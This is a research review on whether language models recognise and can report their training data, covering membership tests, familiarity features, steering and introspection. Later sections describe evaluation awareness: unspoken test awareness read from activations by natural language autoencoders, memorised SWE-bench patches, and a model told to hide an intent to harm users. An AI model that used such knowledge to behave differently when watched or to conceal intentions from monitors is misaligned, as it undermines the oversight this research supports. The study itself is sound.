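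Contamination can also happen when a model practices on benchmark questions without ever training on their written solutions. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2-7B 640 math problems for reinforcement learning. These included 64 from the benchmark MATH-500, while 64 others from the same benchmark stayed out. The reward depended on the final answer, plus a small bonus for its format. They then applied the loss test to the reference solutions:

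| Training | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, middle of training | 0.493 |
| Reinforcement learning, later in training | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56 for both members and non-members, so the likelihood test had no difference to detect. But accuracy rose from 14.1 to 17.0 percent on the problems the model had practiced and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent on the others, which widened the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 points. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.8 to 15.9 points, and more than half of the widening came from the decline on unpracticed problems. The result needs repeating with more problems. If it holds, a model could truthfully report having practiced a question when no likelihood test could confirm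 it.

### Features for known and unknown names

The clearest internal signals of familiarity concern people, places and works. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found them with sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active *features* from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and many respond to something a person can identify, such as a topic or a tone.

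Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

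These features affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused nearly all questions, and they could make it refuse even a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about a player who did not exist. The mechanism seems to partly involve attention. The unknown-name feature makes the later parts of the model that normally retrieve the facts attend less to the name.

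They also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a given name, which is close to asking for a familiarity report. The model's answers were poor to begin with, since it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature on known names weakened that preference, and strengthening the known-name feature on unknown names increased it slightly. So an internal signal of familiarity can influence a model's answer about its own knowledge.

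Familiarity with a name can also be a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models on 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names with a wide range of Wikipedia page views. Probes could separate real names from invented ones in every model family. In the two families with extensive training on Polish text, the probe's score also tended to rise with page views (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

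Two of the Polish models were general models trained further on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that the signal depends on what a model has read, though not on any particular text. In Gemma 4 12B, Brzezinka could also control refusals by shifting the activations along a familiarity direction. The refusal rate rose from 24 to 100 percent for well-known names and fell from 73 percent to zero for unknown ones.

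### A direction between recall and reasoning

If a model handled memorized questions in a distinct "recall mode", that mode might serve as a sign of recognition. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something like this in four families of open models. They gathered questions that mainly require reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and questions that mainly require memory, such as the capital of a country. They then computed a direction r at each layer:

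r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on memory questions

To *steer* a model, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations as it worked:

new activations = h + α × r

A positive α pushes the model toward the reasoning end and a negative one toward the memory end. Well-chosen values usually improved accuracy on both reasoning and memory questions. For example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the reasoning questions in one benchmark rose from 24.2 to 33.5 percent. Coding exercises, including those in MBPP, fell near the middle between reasoning and memory.

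GSM-Symbolic is a set of GSM8K problems rewritten with different numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models toward the memory end, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a very small push slightly improved GSM8K scores. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered from memory. It could also be that the rewritten problems are harder, or that the models trained on similar problems without seeing the ones in GSM8K.

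The direction separates questions by type, not by how often the model saw them in training. "Memory" here includes any fact a model has learned, and the researchers define memorization in reasoning tasks as failing to generalize to altered questions. Two MBPP exercises could lie at the same point along the direction even if the model had trained on one fifty times and never seen the other.

### Knowing a subject and having met an item

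The features for known names have a similar limitation. A model trained last year has learned a lot about LeBron James, so its known-name feature will probably be active on a question about him written today, even though the model cannot have seen that question. MBPP item 297, the list-flattening exercise, mentions no person, place or work, so the feature has no name to detect, however many copies of the item the model trained on.

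An "unknown" name may also have appeared in training. Ferrando and colleagues classified names by whether the model could recall facts about them, and models fail to recall much of their training data. Kazei's test included questions about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won a particular Oscar in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two-thirds of these questions.

In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, academic papers they had not inserted into the training data became easier to predict by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on more text of the same kind. Inserting a paper improved prediction of that paper by only a further 0.023. The model therefore gained almost twice as much from learning about academic papers in general as from seeing a particular one.

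A model that relied on its familiarity with the subject would therefore misclassify many new questions on well-known topics as seen. To separate familiarity with the subject from recognition of the item, researchers could write several similar questions about each of many subjects, some famous and some obscure, and randomly choose which questions to train on. A signal for the subject would differ between LeBron James and a little-known player, while a signal for the item would differ between trained and untrained questions about the same player.

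### Testing whether a model's report depends on the signal

To find out whether the model uses a signal that a probe can extract, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's report changes. They could do this in four steps:

1. Find a direction that separates members from non-members, using items assigned by coin flip, and confirm it on held-out items.
2. Ask the model how likely it is that each held-out item was in its training data.
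3. Remove the direction from the activations and ask again.
4. Restore the direction, strengthen it on non-members and ask again.

If the model's reports depend on the signal, removing it should make them less accurate, and strengthening it should make the model claim to have seen items that are new to it. Removal is the more informative test, because a strong push on the activations can produce behavior that would never occur otherwise. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used pushes about twice as large as the activations.

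A change in the model's report could still have other causes. Pushing by the same amount in random directions, as Ferrando and colleagues also did, shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the answers. Asking unrelated yes-or-no questions can show whether the push simply makes the model say "yes" more often. The push might also act through something related to recognition, such as an internal signal that the model is being tested.

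Kazei gives an example of how misleading a change in a model's wording can be. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along one direction made it start most of its wrong answers like refusals, but only about a third of them became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. The direction seemed to control how the reply began, not the model's knowledge. A push that makes a model begin with "Yes, I have seen this" could work the same way, so researchers would need to vary the wording of the question and also ask for probabilities.

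Exposure might not correspond to a single direction. *From Representation to Readout* found that steering along a direction from supervised fine-tuning improved a membership test only modestly, to an AUC of 0.60, and only when applied across several layers. It found no stable direction after the reinforcement learning that rewards reconstruction. Neither experiment measured the model's reports of familiarity.

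Copying activations between two models does not require finding a single direction. Banaei and colleagues' two OLMo 2 models are well suited to this because their training data differed only in the inserted documents. Both models also went through the same full post-training, so researchers can ask them questions, and 89 percent of the average effect on predictions remained afterward. Documents inserted once would be a poor choice because they leave such a faint trace, but some papers were inserted up to 32 times. Comparing the two models' predictions identified most of the inserted papers once they had between four and eight copies.

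A researcher could ask both models whether they trained on one of these papers, then copy activations from the model that did into the other and ask that second model again. If its answer moves toward "yes" for inserted papers but not for their held-out partners, the answer depends on the trace that training left in the activations. If the answer does not move, the model may be too small, at 1 billion weights, to give useful reports about its training.

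## What models say when asked whether they have seen an item

A model's answer to "Was this text in your training data?" is hard to interpret, because the model can answer "yes" or "no" whether or not it has any trace of the text.

### Where a yes or a no can come from

Suppose a researcher shows a model a paragraph from *Dracula*, and the model replies that the paragraph was in its training data. Training on the paragraph may have left a trace that made the model more likely to say yes. The model could also have inferred the answer, since *Dracula* came out in 1897, the web is full of copies, and developers train on the web. Anyone who recognized the characters could make the same inference, and would usually be right. But a model that relied on this inference would also say yes to a paragraph that its developer had happened to leave out.

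A model can also answer "yes" because models tend to go along with what the user seems to believe, and a question like "You've seen this before, haven't you?" makes that belief plain. Or the model may invent the answer, perhaps adding the name of a dataset, much as models invent references.

A model may answer "no" because it has no trace of the item, because it can't use the trace it has, or because it was trained to give that answer. Developers can train a model to reply that it has no access to its training data, or to be cautious with questions about copyrighted text. A model trained this way might deny having seen the first line of *Moby Dick*. Duarte and colleagues noted in 2024 that model updates were making it harder to prompt for copyrighted content without triggering safeguards.

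These explanations predict different patterns of answers:

| Source of the answer | Members and matched non-members | Famous old passage | Text that plainly postdates training | Question worded to expect a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of exposure | More "yes" for members | Yes | No | Gap between the groups remains |
| Inference | Same rate for both | Yes | No | Little change |
| Agreement | Same rate for both | Follows the wording | Follows the wording | Mostly "no" |
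| Invention | Same rate for both | Erratic | Sometimes "yes" | Erratic |
| Trained denial | "No" for both | No | No | No |

Only the comparison of members with matched non-members isolates a trace. The other tests help explain answers that turn out to be unrelated to membership. Several causes probably act at once, so a model might infer its answer for most items and still be slightly more likely to answer "yes" for members.

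A researcher can distinguish a trained denial from a missing trace by removing the option to refuse and looking at probabilities instead of words. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) removed the option to refuse in a multiple-choice test on books, with the instruction "you may not decline to answer". If a model must answer "yes" or "no" about each item, and its probability of "yes" averages 4 percent for members and 2 percent for non-members, it could answer "no" every time and still have an AUC well above 0.5. If the model has no usable trace, the AUC should stay near 0.5 however the researcher asks.

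### A memory experiment with people and its copy for models

Orhan's 2023 recognition test used matched items but never asked the model anything. It copied a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which people studied sentences and then picked them out from new ones. Orhan drew the study sentences and the foils, the new sentences for comparison, at random from the same collection, so the two groups did not differ systematically in date or style. Orhan ran the procedure four times with fresh draws.

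The results depended on the number of exposures:

| Exposures | Recognition | Recall of ordinary sentences | Recall of random word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high in almost all models | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| 2 | Near perfect in all models | Very high in the best models | Near chance |
| 3 | Near perfect in all models | Near perfect in most models | High in the best models |

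Orhan estimated that every model beat Shepard's participants, even though Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler. But unlike the models, the participants had to judge for themselves which sentence was old.

A lower loss can be very different from a sense of having seen something before. In one of the harder versions, each pair contained a studied sequence of 25 random words and an ordinary sentence that the model had not studied. A single exposure was enough to give the random words the lower loss, partly because they had become easier to predict and partly because training on gibberish had made ordinary sentences harder to predict. It is fair to score this as recognition under Orhan's definition, but some of the effect was not specific to the sequence studied.

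Researchers could turn the experiment into a test of familiarity reports just by asking the model about each sentence instead of comparing losses. The models in the study would have been poorly suited to that test, because they had at most 13 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have asked a model yes-or-no questions about items from its main training data and scored the answers against matched non-members. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *As If We've Met Before*, which introduces a method called COPYCHECK. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct in ten wordings whether it had "seen" a passage from Wikipedia, allowed it to answer only 0 or 1, and recorded the probability of each answer. COPYCHECK classified 64.6 to 68.8 percent of passages correctly, depending on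 their length.

That figure is the accuracy of labels assigned by a program, not of the model's own answers. The program converted the ten probabilities into measures of uncertainty, sorted the passages into two clusters, and labeled the more certain cluster "seen". On several of those measures, a firm "no" scores as certain as a firm "yes".

The passages were also badly matched, since they came from WikiMIA-24, where a text-only classifier can separate members from non-members almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 could have done much better than 69 percent from dates alone. Even so, COPYCHECK labeled 34 to 46 percent of the newer passages as seen. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the model's answers depended on exposure.

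### Certainty as evidence

The main version of COPYCHECK needs access to the model's weights, and it works on whole books:

1. Label every suspected book 1. Collect an equal number of books published after the model's release and label them 0.
2. Cut the books into passages of 512 words and train the model to answer 0 or 1 for each passage.
3. Get ten predictions for each suspected passage from slightly different versions of the trained model. Do this with three different training methods.
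4. Measure the uncertainty of the predictions, combine the results for each book, and sort the books into two clusters. The more certain cluster counts as seen.

Step 2 trains the model to answer 1 for every suspected book, whether or not it had seen the book before, so the answer carries little information. The procedure instead uses the model's certainty, which Li and colleagues expected to be higher for books it had seen before step 2. Their accuracies on seen and unseen books averaged 90.1 percent for LLaMA 7B and 91.6 percent for Llama 2 7B.

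The difference in certainty could also come from the books' ages. All of the unseen books, in both groups, were from 2023 or later, so newer books were sometimes labeled 0 and sometimes 1, while older books were always labeled 1. A model that had not been trained on any of the books could learn from these labels to be more certain about older books than newer ones. The list of "seen" books was also drawn up with OpenAI's models in mind, so it is an assumption that Llama's training data included them.

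Li and colleagues checked whether dates affected the results, using research papers. The non-members were from 2023 and the members from either 2018 or 2022. Average accuracy was about 84 percent in both cases, and they concluded that the method detects exposure and not age. But the members were older than the non-members each time, so a model could have learned to spot papers from 2023. Running the same procedure on GPT-2 with the papers from 2022 and 2023 would be more informative. GPT-2 is older than both groups, so if the method still separated them, exposure could not be the reason.

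*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no more certain about items from their training data. Models trained on the Pile answered four-option questions about causes, some based on items from the Pile and others on newer items. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two sets, and uncertainty was about the same. This is only weak evidence against COPYCHECK's premise that exposure makes models more certain, because several of the models were close to guessing on both sets and had little certainty for exposure to increase.

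### Consistency as evidence

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, borrowed from police interviewing. Their method concerns people and organizations, not single texts. It gives the model a name and a list of clues, such as related places and people, and asks who or what the name refers to. It then repeats the question with variations:

- changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is
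- reordering the clues
- using only some of the clues
- adding the clues one at a time
- replacing one clue with a false one

A program measures how similar a model's repeated answers about a person or organization are, and a classifier trained on known cases uses that similarity to predict whether the name appeared in the model's training data. The idea is that a model with real knowledge will repeat the same facts, while one without it will make up something different each time. The method doesn't ask the model whether it has seen the name, and wouldn't use its opinion if it gave one.

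The AUC reached 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organizations on OpenLLaMA 7B, an open model with known training data. It reached 0.94 for people on Qwen2.5-72B, although that model's training data is unpublished.

The non-members make these scores hard to interpret. Zhu and Yang made each one by joining half of one real name to half of another, so Ada Lovelace and Franz Kafka might become "Ada Kafka". The clues for an invented person came from 20 unrelated Wikipedia pages, while those for a real person all came from that person's own page. Given Lyon, the École des Beaux-Arts and the Paris Salon, a model can describe a French painter every time from the clues alone, but its answers will vary if the clues are a random mixture. Some of Qwen's answers even described the list as "a random assortment of names and dates". The method may therefore largely measure whether the clues belong together.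 A better comparison would use real people with coherent clues, whose pages the model had not trained on.

### Confidence about solving a problem

Familiarity may show up in what a model says it can do. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were confident of solving. The researchers then altered each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15 percent. The models could either answer the altered problems or declare them infeasible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declared 79 percent infeasible, Mistral Large 58 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46 percent.

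Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorized solutions and mistaken this for an ability to reason. If so, a confident "I can solve this" would partly be an unintended report that the problem was familiar. But they did not measure memorization or check whether the original problems, which the models wrote themselves, resembled anything in the training data. Another model made some of the alterations, and manual checks covered only a tenth of the results, so some altered problems may really have been unsolvable.

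The published figures are also inconsistent. A second score measures how often different versions of a problem got different verdicts. Claude's overall score, which should summarize four subject areas, is 0.32, lower than its score in any of them. The instability is probably real, since small errors are unlikely to explain rejection rates this high, but exposure is only one of several possible causes.

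A better test would be to add half of a set of problems to the training data, then ask the model whether it has seen each problem in the full set. The two halves would need to be equally difficult, because a model could be confident about a problem either because it had seen it or because it was easy.

### When the probabilities contain more than the answer

A model may also fail to report information that its predictions contain. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives an example from outside membership testing. In a hidden instruction, Amram told the chat version of Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and so should act helpfully. Amram removed the answers that gave this away, then tried to distinguish the rest from answers written without the instruction.

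One method used the base model, the version from before chat training. It computed the probability of each answer x after two different descriptions of the assistant:

score(x) = log P(x | "secretly wants to harm the user") − log P(x | neutral description)

Summing the scores of 30 answers gave an AUC of 0.94. The other method was to show the chat model the two candidate instructions and ask which one had produced each answer. The chat model's AUC on this task was 0.36, and GPT-4.1's was 0.48.

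The gap disappeared for ordinary answers from a model told to love owls, where the chat model and the base model both reached an AUC of 1.00 against answers written without that instruction. With number sequences from the same two sources, the base model's AUC was only 0.70 and the chat model's was 0.02. An AUC of 0.02 is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction, so the chat model's answers did differ between the two sources, but they pointed to the wrong one.

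These experiments concern hidden instructions, and traces of having seen an item in training may behave differently. But they show why a poor score on the direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. They also give a reason to check for AUCs below 0.5. If a model had learned to deny familiarity mainly with copyrighted books it recognized, its stated probabilities could be consistently lower for books in its training data than for other books.

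### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about what models can report about themselves, including whether a familiarity report could ever depend on a trace. The main issue is *privileged access*, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same text and behavior could not easily match. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or what you say.

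In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues argued that models have some ability to introspect. They found that a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model given the same information about that behavior. But Song and colleagues pointed out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that two models can differ in their training data and general tendencies. Those differences might make a model better at predicting itself without any introspection.

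Song and colleagues studied 21 models, including some that were nearly identical. They asked the models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. This matters for familiarity reports because most membership tests use the same kind of probability. If a model can't report the probability it assigns to a sentence, it probably can't report a small change in that probability caused by training.

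A follow-up by Song and colleagues, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), set a stricter standard, that a self-report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Models did not meet this standard when asked to guess the temperature at which they had written a text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

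Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a different test, whose answer was not in the prompt. He added a pattern representing some concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The models sometimes did, with few false alarms. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such a report must depend on the model's internal state, but they doubt that the model detects the injection itself, because it could be responding to anything unusual.

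To test this, they added a third kind of trial that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When given a separate option for reporting a change in the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

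Singh and colleagues also re-examined tasks in which models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the models. In one task, the classifiers needed only the names of two places or people, perhaps because they could use how common the names are. The same kind of cue could make a model claim to have seen a new question about a famous person.

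Newer evidence favors self-access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without training them for the task. For example, they asked models to predict a particular word of their own next answer without working out the answer first. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But most of the other models were not closely related to the models they were predicting, so Song and colleagues' objection to Binder's result applies too.

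Another experiment, reported on the forum LessWrong in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, measured models' choices instead of their self-reports. Models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Their choices correlated with whether they had answered the question correctly earlier, but the correlation was at most 0.32, and question length and other surface cues explained part of it.

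The case that models have some limited access to their own internal states seems reasonable, but none of these experiments tested questions about training data. Lindsey also made strong, deliberate changes to the activations, and a single exposure to an item in training leaves nothing comparable. The negative result on sentence probabilities is more relevant, and it suggests that models would struggle to report a faint trace.

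For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require that the report come from a representation *of* an internal state, and not just be caused by that state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large could be accurate without any self-monitoring. A familiarity report could be useful without meeting this requirement if a trace reliably caused the model to say "yes" to members and not to comparable non-members.

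### The comparison a familiarity report has to win

A model's reports show that it is using its own trace only if they are more accurate than two alternatives on the same items. The first is a blind baseline, such as a classifier that counts words. It can pick up dates, formats and typical words, but it can't take into account that *Dracula* is famous or that developers like to train on school math problems. The second is another language model, which can use such facts when it is shown the item and asked whether the first model trained on it.

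Suppose a model's reports have an AUC of 0.70, the blind baseline scores 0.58, and the second model's guesses score 0.69. General knowledge could then explain nearly all of the first model's 0.12 advantage over the baseline. If the second model scored 0.59 instead, general knowledge would be a much less likely explanation.

The choice of second model matters for the same reasons as the choice of reference model in a membership test. If the second model also trained on the items, as is likely with popular benchmarks, the two models could tie even though both recognize the items. If the second model is weaker, or knows less about the kind of data that the first model's developer uses, the first model could do better without any memory of the items.

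The best second model is therefore one that differs only in whether it trained on the items. Banaei and colleagues' pair of OLMo 2 models comes close, with a held-out partner for every inserted document. Suppose the model that trained on the inserted documents gives them an average probability of 58 percent of having been in its data, and gives their held-out partners 52 percent. The other model gives the same two groups 51 and 50 percent. The effect of exposure on the reports is then

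(58 − 51) − (52 − 50) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting the second model's answers removes differences in how familiar the documents look to any reader, and subtracting the answers for the partners removes any general shift from training on more documents of the same kind.

A small study could easily miss an effect of this size. Among tests that used only the target model's own probabilities, the best had an AUC of 0.566 on documents inserted once, and the loss test had 0.519. If a model's reports were as informative as the best of these tests, a study would need about 240 members and 240 non-members for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the reports were only as informative as the loss test, the study would need nearly 3,000 of each.

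A sensible first test would use documents that appeared many times in training. The average effect on predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, so 32 copies had about 31 times the effect of one. If a model's reports were still no better than the second model's guesses at 32 copies, even with refusals ruled out, a weak trace from training would no longer be a good explanation.

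## Whether models mention recognition without being asked

Asking a model directly whether it saw an item in training can bias the answer, because models tend to agree with the user and developers may have trained them to deny it. Remarks that a model makes unprompted while working on a problem avoid some of this bias. The obvious place to look for them is the model's chain of thought, though several kinds of remark there can resemble reports of familiarity without being any such report.

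### Tests, benchmarks and items

During a test, a model might notice three different things:

- **Test awareness:** someone is evaluating it.
- **Benchmark identification:** the question comes from a particular benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified.
- **Item recognition:** it met this very question in training.

Only item recognition requires exposure to the item. A question with four lettered options looks like a test even to a reader who has never seen it. Identifying the benchmark takes some knowledge of benchmarks, but a model can learn what SWE-bench tasks look like from papers that describe them. If a researcher wrote a new Django issue and presented it in the same format, a model could correctly call it a test but wrongly attribute it to SWE-bench Verified. Conversely, if a student pasted a benchmark question into a chat as homework, a model might recognize the question without treating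 it as a test.

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the unusual structure of a web-search question as suspicious, then worked out that the question came from the benchmark BrowseComp. The model could have done both without having trained on that question.

### GPT-5.2 and the `edit_only` parameter

OpenAI audited models' recall of SWE-bench tasks by pressing them for details, but it had first seen signs of contamination in its own models' ordinary work. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly specify. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code was a development version of 4.1, which might predate the parameter, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

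OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model knew Django's release notes. Django did add the parameter in 4.1. The version number is weak evidence, since a feature missing from a development version of 4.1 would naturally be added in 4.1 or soon after. The exact name is better evidence that the model had read something written after the fix, although a good programmer might guess such a plain name.

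The comment about hidden tests shows test awareness, but GPT-5.2 does not say in the published passage that it had seen the task. A developer who had read the release notes but never heard of SWE-bench could have written the same thing about the parameter. GPT-5.2 recalled background knowledge relevant to the answer, which gave it an advantage because the tests reject solutions without the parameter. Since ordinary training keeps no record of sources, the model may have been unable to tell whether it learned the parameter's name from the release notes, Django's later code or a copy of the benchmark.

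Recall can also appear in a model's answer after it has worked through the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a SWE-bench problem on which the model derived, built and tested its own fix, then at the end seemed to "recall" the reference patch, including its exact helper functions. Anthropic looks for such cases in the patches, not in what the model says about them. A Claude-based auditor compares each patch with the reference patch and estimates the probability of memorization, discounting any overlap that a competent solution would have anyway. With a cut-off of 0.7, the screening removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Because a single suspicious attempt by any of the models compared was enough to remove a problem, these figures don't measure Mythos Preview's own rate of memorization.

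### Cutting off the reasoning

A model might have memorized an answer and still write out a full solution. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) test for this with the Zero-CoT (chain of thought) Probe, which makes the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. For an open model, they write the start of the reply themselves, up to where the final answer belongs, but they can only instruct a commercial model to give just the answer.

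A correct answer could still come from calculation inside the model, so the model also needs to be tested on equally hard questions that it has not memorized. Rewording each question and changing its numbers produces these. For example, one GSM8K question asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. The altered version requires the same steps for a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch. Its answer is 270, so remembering "160" doesn't help.

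They tried this on two math models with about 7 billion weights each. The developers had confirmed that the training portions of GSM8K and MATH were in the models' training data. GSM1K, a set of similar school problems, came out after both models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning:

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
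|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K | 23.5 | not tested | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K | 16.0 | not tested | 21.5 |

The GSM1K rows are a control. If new numbers made questions harder in general, accuracy should have fallen there too, but it didn't fall significantly for either model. On GSM8K and MATH, most of the advantage remained after rewording, so the models had learned more than the exact wording.

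When Qwen2.5-Math could reason in full, it got 95.8 percent of the original GSM8K questions right and 96.2 percent of those with new numbers, so the 12.4-point gap had disappeared. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks memorization. This is clearly right in the sense that nobody could detect the exposure from the model's ordinary scores. But the model solved 96 percent of the altered questions, so it hardly needed its memory of the originals and may not have used it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model was reciting remembered answers and adding the reasoning for show.

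They also deliberately contaminated two models. For each model, they split a set of questions in half, wrote six paraphrases of every question in one half, and trained the model on the paraphrases, first directly and then with reinforcement learning. When one model answered without reasoning, its accuracy on the half used for training fell from 26.1 percent on the original questions to 17.5 percent with new numbers. On the other half, it fell from 13.8 to 12.3 percent. The drop was therefore about 7 points larger on the half used for training. For the second model, the difference was about 8 points. The difference was still present after reinforcement learning, which can hide contamination from loss tests.

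Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a score called Contamination Confidence. If p is the p-value of the gap and is below about 0.37,

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

For p = 0.01, B is 8.0 and the confidence is 0.89. The paper presents this confidence as the probability of contamination, starting from even odds. But B is the strongest support a given p-value could give to contamination, so the confidence is better read as an upper limit on that probability. It also can't go below 0.5, so no result can count as evidence that a model is clean. I would put more weight on the accuracy gaps.

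The probe tests whole benchmarks. A gap of 12.4 points on 500 questions amounts to about 62 questions, but the probe can't identify which ones, because a model also gets some unfamiliar questions right without reasoning. So it can show that a model has remembered answers without mentioning it, but not which questions the model should have said it recognized.

### Translating activations into words

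Researchers can also look for suspicions that a model does not write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates activations into text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them.
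2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

They measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations)

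Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8. The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable mainly because, in an earlier stage, both copies train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

To look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and translated the activations at each token into a description. They flagged the response if another model judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. They separately checked what Opus 4.6 had written for suspicion that it was being tested.

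Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that on 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, the translations indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated. The figure was 16 percent on a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and below 1 percent in ordinary use of Claude's chat service. Across 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model voiced awareness more than 5 percent of the time only on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. On SWE-bench Verified, the model therefore voiced awareness at most 5 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the translations.

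Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness identify a benchmark only by its style, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 recognized a quarter of the problems. One on SWE-bench was "Consistent with swebench task format". Others mentioned a "GPQA-style question" or the conventions of MMLU questions in Hausa and Yoruba. A newly written question in the same style could produce the same descriptions.

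In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests. A chemistry question from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made, with the same measurements and the same four candidates. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise. If awareness had depended on recognizing the facts of a question, it should have fallen less. But the rewriting also removed the original wording, so the experiment can't rule out that the models had recognized familiar phrases.

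### How far to trust the translations

The translations seem to carry information about what the model is doing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the activations toward or away from test awareness, the measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. They also edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. In one case, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". After they changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, it switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

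The percentages are harder to interpret. Because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a response, a small rate per token can become a large rate per response. If flags fell independently, a rate of 0.6 percent per token would flag 26 percent of responses. Comparison with real chats makes it unlikely that stray flags explain the whole figure, but chats are a poor match for coding tasks. A better control is a set of 50 real coding sessions. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. The researchers treat the percentages as useful for comparing conditions, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

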